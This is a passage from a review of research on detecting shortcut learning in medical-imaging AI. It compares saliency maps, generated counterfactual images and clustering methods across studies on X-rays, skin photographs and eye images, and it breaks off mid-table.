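The saliency value is largest for the pixels that differ most from the average, such as white letters on a dark background. An investigator who saw the text highlighted would conclude that the model reads it, although the model responds only to contrast. Something similar may explain the COVID-19 maps that highlighted text when overall pixel intensity was the likelier cue.

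### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this question most directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and to recognise dog breeds. In each task they added a cue to the training images of one class: a small text tag (the hospital label "MGH" on the hand X-rays), stripes, or a blurred background.

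To check that the networks had learned the cue, they then added it to images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut model only if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10% for every cue and class.

The team compared maps using a similarity score, on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 strong. They made these comparisons:

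- To test detection of a known cue, they compared the shortcut model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue.
- To test for false alarms, they compared the normal model's map of the same image with that ideal map, and with the shortcut model's map.
- To simulate an unknown cue, they compared the two models' maps of images without the cue. If these look alike, an investigator who has no image with the cue won't notice anything wrong.

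The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while calculating the gradient.

| Map | Tag: shortcut model vs ideal | Tag: normal model vs ideal | Images without the tag: shortcut vs normal model | Blur: shortcut model vs ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
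| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it, in some cases nearly as strongly. The input gradient scored 0.65 when the model used the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. On the dog photographs the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the normal model's map looked more like evidence of a shortcut than the map of the model that had one. Guided backpropagation showed a known tag most clearly but also gave the most false alarms on the hand X-rays. None of the methods found the blur, even though the team knew which area they had blurred.

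The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of the tag when it was absent from the image. But every method except guided backpropagation scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which on the paper's scale means the two models' maps looked rather different. In principle, that difference could alert somebody, but it might be ordinary variation between training runs, because the paper includes no comparison between two normal models. An investigator with a single finished model would also have no normal model to compare it with.

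The team also tested two alternatives to saliency maps. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a model's score for a class depends on a concept, which the investigator defines with example images. When the team tested for each shortcut directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only for medically relevant parts of the hand, the results for the shortcut model and the normal model were too similar to reveal the shortcut. The second method ranks the training images that most influenced a model's answer. It identified tagged training images only if the investigator had thought to start from a tagged image.

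### People who had not been warned

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them that the model might be relying on a misleading cue. The table gives the median ratings.

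| Explanation shown | Normal model: unwarned / warned | Shortcut model: unwarned / warned |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| None | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

Unwarned participants did not clearly reject the shortcut model, whichever explanation they saw. Among warned participants, only those given TCAV scores clearly rejected it. The maps may still have had some effect. Unwarned participants who saw them rated the shortcut model 3, compared with 4 among those who saw no explanation, and the paper marks the result as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a neutral rating would not have kept the model out of use. The study is also weak evidence about radiologists, who would at least know what belongs in an X-ray.

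In an earlier experiment, too, the maps showed the shortcut but people made little use of it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The maps closely matched a mask of the background, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but participants who saw them still didn't convincingly reject the model.

A famous demonstration seems to contradict these results. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed 27 students a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, and then heat maps that highlighted the snow behind the wolves. The researchers had trained the classifier badly on purpose, with hand-picked pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, although people often retell the episode as if they had discovered the fault. Twelve of the students, nearly half, suggested that snow might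 matter before they saw the maps. Afterwards 25 did, so the maps clearly helped. It is also easy to recognise that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, but rarely as easy to recognise that a grey patch on an X-ray is irrelevant to a diagnosis.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues were hard to interpret. In a trial with made-up heat maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 for detecting a known cue, but pure noise scored 0.965. (Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between random images, so the problem must depend on details such as how the noise is scaled.)

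Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a program. They trained 200 networks on pictures of simple shapes, 100 with a planted shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a classifier to tell from a heat map which kind of network had produced it, and tested the classifier on maps from networks that were not used in its training. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Planted cue | All images | Cue's class, cue absent | Other classes, cue absent |
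|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% | 69% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 86% | 61% |

The middle column is surprising because the program could usually recognise a shortcut model from its map of an image that did not contain the cue, even when the cue was noise, which has no specific location. Maps therefore hold more information than Adebayo's participants could use, and the team writes that people often can't perceive it. But the program learned from 140 networks that the researchers had deliberately trained with or without shortcuts. Someone looking for an unsuspected cue has no such examples to train a program on, and X-rays vary far more than drawings of hearts and ovals.

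### Which maps did best on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, compared a wider range of methods on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart. The planted cue was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted black area covering the bottom of the image. The researchers added the cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased images and to none of the others. The internal AUC rose with each increase and came close to 1.0 at 100%, so networks scored higher on the usual test by using the shortcut.

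They measured what share of the cue's pixels fell within the top 10% of the map, using only images where adding the cue had reversed the model's answer. They also checked whether the map changed when the cue was added. A good map should do well on both measures.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP hides parts of an image in many combinations and uses the changes in the score to estimate how much each part contributed. It was excellent at finding the tag but much less effective with the vertical lines, probably because the small tag fitted inside one of the segments it hides. Attri-Net is itself a classifier, rather than a way of explaining an existing model. It first produces a map for each disease and then bases its answer on that map. It was the only method that highlighted the lines in a way people could easily interpret.

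The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the cue to a similar degree whether or not the model relied on it, which is consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study. SHAP's success is weaker evidence for saliency maps than it seems, because SHAP alters the image and observes the result, which makes it more like the experiment with inked moles than like a gradient-based method.

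Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding false reliance on a cue. Their experiment supports this for cues that are visible and confined to one place. But they scored the maps with a program that was given the cue's location, and left tests with human viewers to future work. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), shows that the model can also produce a single summary picture for each disease. After training on X-rays with a planted tag, the picture for an enlarged heart contained the legible words "CXR-ROOM1", which would be hard to miss even for someone who had never heard of the tag. But few unplanned shortcuts will appear as readable text, and a hospital can't get such a picture from a product built on an ordinary network.

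### When the map improves and the model does not

Investigators often treat a map that highlights the wrong area as evidence of a shortcut, and one that highlights the lungs as reassurance. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started out believing this. If so, they reasoned, forcing a model to use the right area should improve both its map and its performance on new data.

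It worked on artificial pictures, where the network had to count crosses and a box in one corner revealed the answer. They then tried X-rays. For enlarged hearts, they combined images from PadChest and the NIH collection so that 90% of the diseased training images came from PadChest, and reversed the proportions in the test set. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction of the X-ray beam. They tried several training methods that penalise a network for using anything outside an approved area, which was a central circle in the heart images and the boxes radiologists had drawn around the disease in the pneumonia images.

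The table gives the test AUC and the overlap between the model's integrated-gradients map and the approved area. Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, so 1.0 is a perfect match.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC / overlap | Pneumonia: AUC / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the misleading link | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.10 |
| Ordinary, with the misleading link | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
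| Pixels outside the area shuffled | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.08 |
| Penalty if outside pixels change the network's features (ActDiff) | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.02 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the area (GradMask) | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.08 |

ActDiff raised the pneumonia model's AUC from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.68, but the model's saliency map overlapped less with the disease than before. In the heart experiment, ActDiff had a much better map than the best ordinary model (0.58 against 0.42), but its AUC was 0.20 lower. Viviano and colleagues write that they now doubt whether saliency maps can diagnose this kind of failure.

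This is probably partly because the cues had no fixed location. Changing the direction of the beam alters the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can pick up that cue from the lungs alone. The experiments were also small and used severe reversals, as the team acknowledges, and a milder shortcut might behave differently. But they do show that a network can rely on a shortcut even when its saliency map is centred on the lungs.

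A map that mostly misses the disease can come from a reasonably good model, as the first row of the table shows. The ordinary pneumonia model had no misleading link to exploit and reached an AUC of 0.76, but the overlap between its maps and the radiologists' boxes was only 0.10. Since the team showed as many map pixels as there were pixels in the boxes, roughly 18% of the boxed area was highlighted.

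Direct comparisons with radiologists also raise doubts about saliency maps. An early one, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), tested eight methods on collapsed lungs and pneumonia and concluded that their use in medicine needs more scrutiny, according to a summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of three did the same to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but it overlapped with the first group's outlines 26.6% less on average than the second group did. It did worst on small or intricately shaped findings, though it beat the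 radiologists on two others.

Saporta and colleagues' result for medical devices, a category that includes chest drains, matters most for shortcuts. The model recognised devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map fell on a device in only 36% of cases. They caution that either the model or the map could be responsible for such a miss. The model might, for instance, infer a device from other signs of a very sick patient. Either way, an investigator who used these maps to look for drains would often have looked in the wrong place. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reported that clinics were already using saliency maps for quality control of chest X-ray software.

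### Did maps come first in the documented cases?

Tests with planted cues can't show how often saliency maps have helped in practice, but some real cases support their use. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues wrote that maps made them suspect their pneumonia networks, and the dates suggest that maps led Zech to the word PORTABLE. Other papers that might seem to be examples offer weaker support.

Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, named the problem after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. An MRI scan is a stack of slices, and the public dataset included only some of them. Wallis and Buvat propose that radiologists' choice of slices introduced a bias. If different tumours tend to grow in different parts of the brain, for example, the choice of slice alone could hint at the diagnosis.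 According to their abstract, they found the problem through experiments that classified tumours accurately without any information about the tumour itself, an approach closer to blacking out the lungs than to reading a heat map. The abstract doesn't mention saliency maps or what first made them suspicious.

Saliency maps have a larger role in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), which studied networks that learn to describe images before they are given a diagnostic task. One was PubMedCLIP, trained on medical images. The team built a COVID-19 classifier on top of it using 2,597 NIH X-rays and 535 from Cohen's collection. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients in Cohen's collection as having COVID-19.

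They then used BiLRP, which explains why a network regards two images as similar by drawing lines between the matching parts. For pairs of infected patients, the lines connected pieces of text printed on both X-rays. They present the uneven error rates first, then the maps as an explanation. They also point out that the maps, unlike the error rates, required no knowledge of where the images came from. That is an advantage, but the team had deliberately recreated a flawed way of combining datasets, and DeGrave and colleagues had reported text as a shortcut four years earlier. The maps therefore found an already suspected cue in a new kind of network.

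The same paper has a better candidate from outside medicine. When the team examined why two other pretrained networks treated photographs of fish as similar, the maps highlighted the people holding the fish. They then tested the networks on photographs that all contained a person, so that people no longer helped to tell one kind of fish from another. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one network and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other.

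Kauffmann and colleagues also found a way to map cues that have no specific location. They added a calculation that converts the image into waves of different frequencies and back again. This leaves the model's answer unchanged but allows the map to show which frequencies, as well as which pixels, contributed to it. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry fine texture. For a simple program that spots faulty factory products, ordinary maps highlighted mostly the defects, along with some unexplained background. The frequency maps traced the background to very fine detail. The team confirmed that the program relied on this detail by switching to a smoother way of resizing the images, which removes it. The share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Similar maps might have helped with the COVID-19 models, where researchers settled on pixel intensity only by elimination.

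*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* also uses heat maps. Developers commonly remove the skull from brain scans before training. The study's preprint, *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025), describes training the same network on scans with and without the skull, and on versions reduced to pure black and white. The researchers compared the networks' performance and heat maps, and concluded that removing the skull makes networks rely more on the brain's volume and less on its tissue. The maps were part of the evidence, but the black-and-white images preserve outlines and destroy most texture, so the experiment was already designed around that hypothesis. Brain volume is also an established marker of Alzheimer's disease, so this is a shortcut only in a loose sense.

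### Comparing maps instead of reading them

Reading saliency maps by eye is slow and can lead viewers to see what they expect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduces OSCAR, a method that replaces this visual inspection with a statistical comparison of three models. The first is the disease model being examined. The second predicts a patient attribute, such as sex, from the same kind of image. The third is a reference model for the disease, trained on data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated.

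OSCAR divides every map into regions and ranks them by importance, then takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. Each model ends up with one ranking. If the disease model and the sex model rank regions alike, the disease model may be using sex. But they might agree for an innocent reason, such as both relying on the lower chest, where fluid collects. So OSCAR first predicts each of the two rankings from the reference model's ranking and keeps only the errors of prediction, *e*. It then calculates the correlation between the two sets of errors:

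ρ = corr(*e*_disease, *e*_sex)

A value near 1 means that the disease model departs from the reference model in the same regions as the sex model does.

The researchers tested this on fluid around the lungs, using a training set of 10,000 X-rays in which all but 50 showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the team raised the share of exceptions to 40%. For brain scans with a similar link between sex and Alzheimer's disease, the correlation was 0.89.

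Attribute prediction would have missed this difference, because sex could be predicted almost equally well from the features of both models, with an AUC of 0.924 for the model with the shortcut and 0.909 for the balanced model. The contrast between the two methods supports the claim that OSCAR measures something closer to a model's use of sex than to its presence in the features.

The correlations are probably less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. In one of the networks, Grad-CAM produces a map of only 49 values for each X-ray, and the researchers enlarged these maps and divided them into more than 49 regions. The values in neighbouring regions therefore rise and fall together, but the test shuffles them as though they were independent. The correlation also fell steadily as the training data became more balanced, which is better evidence.

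The team also tried to repair the models by giving less weight to the suspect regions. On photographs of faces, where a network had learned to associate blond hair with women, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30% for one network and fell slightly for the other. One explanation the researchers offer is that fluid appears in different places on different X-rays, so the regions that matter for the diagnosis vary too.

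OSCAR can detect a shortcut that no radiologist could see, and nobody has to guess what the cue looks like or where it is. But someone still has to suspect that the model is relying on sex, find each patient's sex in the records and train two more models. The images must also line up well enough for a given region to show the same anatomy in every patient.

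## What have generated counterfactual images revealed?

A counterfactual image, unlike a saliency map, can show which feature of a region affects a model's prediction, such as the colour or the texture of the skin around a mole. In two large studies, doctors who viewed these images named cues that nobody had listed in advance, including a pink tint in skin photographs and eyeliner in photographs of eyes. The researchers confirmed only the tint on real photographs.

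### How the images are made

Call the original image *x*, the altered image *x*′ and the model's score *F*. In general terms, the program looks for an *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

*A*(*F*(*x*′), *t*) + λ*d*(*x*, *x*′) + μ*R*(*x*′)

*A* measures how far the score is from a target *t*, such as a score low enough to count as benign. *d* measures how much the image has changed, and *R* measures how unrealistic it looks. The researcher sets λ and μ. If λ is too high, the image changes too little to alter the model's answer. If λ is too low, the program may draw a different mole.

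Without the realism term, the easiest solution is usually useless. Suppose an invented model's score is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, with every weight either +0.001 or −0.001. Making each pixel brighter or darker by 1% of the brightness range, according to the sign of its weight, would be invisible to people but would move the score by 50,176 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.5. A generator, a network trained to draw images like those in a collection, makes this kind of solution much less likely because it can't easily draw such a pattern.

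Methods differ mainly in the generator and in what steers it. Image-translation networks, like those in the COVID-19 audit, learn to make one group of images look like another. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) points out that they can do this without reference to any particular classifier. Their changes therefore show how the two groups differ, and someone still has to test whether the classifier reacts. StyleGAN-based methods use a generator whose internal settings tend to control separate visible features, so researchers can change one feature at a time. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. To make a counterfactual, they add noise to the original and then remove it in small steps, with each step nudged towards the target answer.

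### Five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited how five systems tell melanomas from harmless look-alikes. DeepDerm reproduces the 2017 Stanford network and was trained on the same images. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic model whose later version is approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. The fifth system is a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

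The team trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two collections, the dermoscopic images of the ISIC archive and the ordinary photographs of Fitzpatrick17k. From each image, the generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other, rather than with the original, cancels out any change the generator makes to every image.

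DeGrave and colleagues also corrected a flaw in an existing method. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which makes the generator produce more realistic images. In the original method, this network compared generated "malignant" images only with real images that the classifier labelled malignant. The generator could therefore be rewarded for adding anything typical of those images, including features the classifier didn't use. The corrected method compares the generated images with all real images.

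The researchers discarded generated images with visible flaws and kept the 192 photographs that had produced usable images for all five classifiers, which gave 960 pairs. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant. For the first 100 pairs, each described the differences in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could add to it. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, the work would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

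| Feature in the drawings | Effect on the classifiers | Medical value |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards melanoma for DeepDerm and both apps | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Dermatologists use it |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varies | May reflect sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
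| Hair around the lesion | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images | May hint at the body part |
| Prominent skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May hint at body part or age |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | Skin tone or lighting |
| Pinker image | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma | Probably lighting or colour balance |

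The classifiers used many of the same features as dermatologists. For every classifier, the most common change in the counterfactual images was darker pigment in the lesion. Darker surrounding skin, a more worrying change, was most prominent for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. However, the generators could not separate skin tone from lighting.

Although DeepDerm is a copy of the Stanford network, the audit doesn't establish whether the Stanford network used rulers as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues don't mention rulers among the influential features, but they warn that their method gives little information about features that rarely appear in the images examined.

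### Checking the pink tint on real photographs

To test whether tint affected the classifiers, the team shifted the colours of all 20,260 ISIC images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker photographs got lower scores from DeepDerm and higher scores from Scanoma, as expected from the generated images. The largest change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output. Because these were real photographs with only their colour changed, the result confirms that the classifiers respond to colour.

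DeGrave and colleagues treat the result as support for the other features too, but they tested only colour. They chose it because software can change it cleanly, whereas no existing technique could reliably add or remove a pigment network without altering something else. The evidence for hair and skin grooves still comes from generated images. Researchers could test hair as Winkler's team tested ink, by photographing the same lesions before and after shaving.

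The pink tint is one of the best candidates for a shortcut discovered through counterfactual images. The dermatologists could write down whatever they saw, and someone browsing the images would have struggled to guess that pinkness pushed two classifiers in opposite directions. The preprint called skin texture and colour balance "previously unreported" influences. DeGrave's dissertation, which contains a later version of the study, drops that phrase. It also says that the counterfactual images for some classifiers "displayed" irregular pigment networks, whereas the preprint said that the classifiers based decisions on them.

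Even for the tint, the researchers confirmed only that the classifiers depended on colour, not where that dependence came from. They suspect that differences in how clinics took or processed the photographs taught the classifiers to use colour, but they do not report measuring whether pinker training images were more often benign or malignant.

### Eyeliner and collarbones

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx, a StyleGAN-based method, to eight prediction tasks at Google. They trained a generator to reproduce each image without changing the classifier's output. They then varied each of the generator's internal settings and kept those that changed the classifier's output most. A panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists discussed what each setting changed and why it might matter.

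The table gives a selection of the changes that raised each prediction.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Change that raised the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner | Probable confounding |
| Front of the eye | High long-term blood sugar | 0.70 | Thinner pale ring around the iris | Possible effect of who stayed in the screening programme |
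| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower arteries | Known association |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible deep blood vessels | Opposite of earlier research |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | Larger left heart chamber | Known sign |
| Chest X-ray | Black patient | 0.96 | Lower collarbones | Probable confounding |

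The team planned to examine only classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or higher, but three of the eight were clearly below that. A weak classifier can still have a clear shortcut, but its counterfactual images are less useful for learning about the disease.

Eyeliner doesn't affect haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, but women tend to have less haemoglobin than men and are more likely to wear eyeliner. Thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female. In a blog post about the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) called the result surprising but "retrospectively obvious", which suggests that nobody on the team had been looking for it. The eyeliner result therefore has about as good a claim as the pink tint to be a genuine discovery. However, the study describes no test on real photographs, such as photographing the same people with and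 without make-up. The generated images show that the classifier responds to something that changes along with the eyeliner, and the eyeliner itself is the most likely explanation.

A thicker ring around the iris lowered the model's blood sugar prediction, even though both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remained may therefore have been unusually healthy, and the model may have learned a pattern created by those referrals.

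Collarbones look higher on X-rays taken from front to back, usually in a hospital bed. Because Black patients are admitted to hospital more often, the panel expected high collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race, but the generated images showed that they lowered it. The team then checked its own collection and found that White patients made up a larger share of the front-to-back X-rays, which probably explains the result. Collarbone height is therefore a plausible cue for the race predictions that Gichoya and colleagues couldn't explain, though it is unlikely to be the only one.

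The panel also suspected that a cue for abnormal chest X-rays came from the use of portable machines, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind of exposure was involved. In the results section, overexposed, darker images raised the prediction, while the abstract and discussion attribute the effect to underexposure. Zech had raised the same concern about portable machines in 2018.

### Animations for radiologists

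Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, used a simpler generator for chest X-rays. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers *z*, and a decoder *D*, which draws the image again from those numbers. Their method shifts the numbers in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest, and draws the result:

*z*_λ = *z* + λ ∂*F*(*D*(*z*))/∂*z*,  *x*′ = *D*(*z*_λ)

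Here λ sets the size of the shift, and a negative value removes signs of the disease. Varying λ over a range produces a short animation in which a heart might swell and shrink. The autoencoder doesn't have to be trained with the classifier, so the method works on many classifiers that are already trained.

Two radiologists judged 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, once with saliency maps and once with the animations. The animations raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Their confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by a statistically insignificant 0.04 points, so the animations did not help them catch mistakes.

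One of the radiologists became sure that the model sometimes predicted a collapsed lung "just because there is a chest tube". But Oakden-Rayner had published a description of this problem more than three years earlier, and the radiologist wrote that the model struggled with collapsed lungs under both methods. The study therefore can't show that the animations revealed the shortcut.

### Erasing a cue that someone already suspects

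Earlier comparisons of patients with and without drains could not prove that a model used the drain. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) developed a way to test this by editing the drain and running the disease model on the original and edited images. They steered a diffusion model with a second classifier that recognises the suspected cue, and aimed to change the drain without altering the disease. At each step, their method also restores the original pixels wherever the draft differs little from them.

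To validate the method, they built training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the cue. At 50%, the cue and the disease were unrelated. The disease model's output runs from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average size of the change in that output when the program added or removed the cue.

| Diagnosis and cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
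| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Skin cancer, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The model's output changed more when the link between pacemakers and the diagnosis was stronger, so the method measures something real. But editing pacemakers changed the output by 0.12 even when pacemakers were useless for the diagnosis. Those changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, which suggests they were side effects of the editing. A hospital with only a finished model, and no balanced one to compare it with, could mistake them for evidence of a shortcut unless it also checked their direction.

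Erasing drains worked less well than adding them. In the model whose training images showed a drain in every case of collapsed lung, adding one raised the score by 0.22 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The program may have left traces of the drain behind. The user must also name the cue in advance and train a classifier to recognise it, so the method can only test for shortcuts the user already suspects.

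### Changes that come from the generator

Generators learn from the same kind of data as classifiers, so they can pick up the same misleading links. This matters for *RoentMod*, a tool published in 2026 that edits a chest X-ray according to a written prompt, such as a request for a lung mass. Its developers suspected that models trained to recognise many diseases use one disease as a shortcut for another, so they tested four existing models. In Ark+, a large general-purpose model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every disease tested by 20 to 58 percentile points.

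Two radiologists found 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. But for most prompts meant to produce something else, they also saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images. A model that gave those images a higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore have been right. The unintended enlarged hearts explain higher hernia scores less convincingly, so the developers' suspicion is probably partly correct. The developers also warn that edited images may contain changes that no radiologist can see.

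A generator can also fail to reproduce the cue a classifier uses. When Cohen and colleagues passed X-rays through their autoencoder without asking for any change, the classifiers' scores for diseased images fell by an average of 0.12, so the autoencoder had already removed something the classifiers used. If that was a thin tube or a faint trace of the scanner, no animation could have revealed it. Lang and colleagues warn that StyleGAN similarly struggles with clinical skin photographs, where backgrounds, distances and lighting vary widely. They also found changes that their experts could see but couldn't describe clearly or explain.

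Researchers can treat a generated image as only a source of hypotheses and check them by editing real images. The colour experiment did this for skin photographs, and DeGrave's earlier team did it for COVID-19 models by swapping text between X-rays. These checks can show that the generator invented a cue, but they can't reveal a shortcut that never appeared in the generated images. Finding no shortcut in those images is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

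*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes a way to turn "healthy" images into "diseased" ones using only the classifier, without a separate generator. The method's developers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful for auditing models.

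## Can software find shortcuts without a human hypothesis?

Software can reduce thousands of images to a few groups worth looking at. A person, or more recently a language model, must still work out what the images in a group have in common and whether that feature is a sign of disease. In most published tests, these programs recovered cues that the researchers had planted or already knew about. The two new finds were the padding around photographs of aeroplanes and the cables of heart monitors on chest X-rays. Researchers confirmed the padding shortcut by changing the padding, but the team that reported the cables did no such test.

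### Sorting heat maps into groups

Checking heat maps one at a time is slow, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that individual maps can't establish that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced SpRAy, a program that sorts the heat maps for a whole dataset, and tried it on everyday photographs.

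SpRAy first makes a heat map for every image of one class. It passes the model's score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. The pixel values then add up to the score. Next, the program shrinks the maps to the same small size, calculates how similar each pair is, and looks for groups of maps that resemble each other but not the rest.

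To decide how many groups there are, the program puts the similarities in a matrix *S* and each map's total similarity to the others in a diagonal matrix *D*. It then calculates the eigenvalues of

*L* = *D* − *S*.

Each well-separated group produces one eigenvalue near zero, so a jump after the second-smallest eigenvalue suggests two groups. In an invented example, four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1, and the jump after 0.2 correctly indicates two groups. A person then looks at the images in each group.

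SpRAy produced four groups of maps for an older type of classifier that recognised horses. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings. The maps in the remaining two highlighted a line of text giving the photograph's source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting this text onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. However, this shortcut was already known. The paper cites earlier work for it and explains it from individual maps before turning to SpRAy.

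The aeroplane shortcut was previously unknown. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so software had padded the edges of the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The team had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used the padding. SpRAy then grouped together aeroplane maps that highlighted it. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly. Because they reported that their own search had failed, this is unusually good evidence that a program led people to a shortcut they would otherwise have missed.

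### The same approach on medical images

SpRAy had split the horse text into two groups because it appeared in different places on upright and wide pictures. This sensitivity to position is a problem for cues that can appear anywhere in an image. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found that the heat maps of melanoma images with rulers were scattered among those of other melanomas. The images with rulers formed a group only when the team compared how much each of the network's internal units contributed to the answer, regardless of location.

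They tested several such searches on images with both known and planted cues.

| Images | Cues already known | Planted cue |
|---|---|---|
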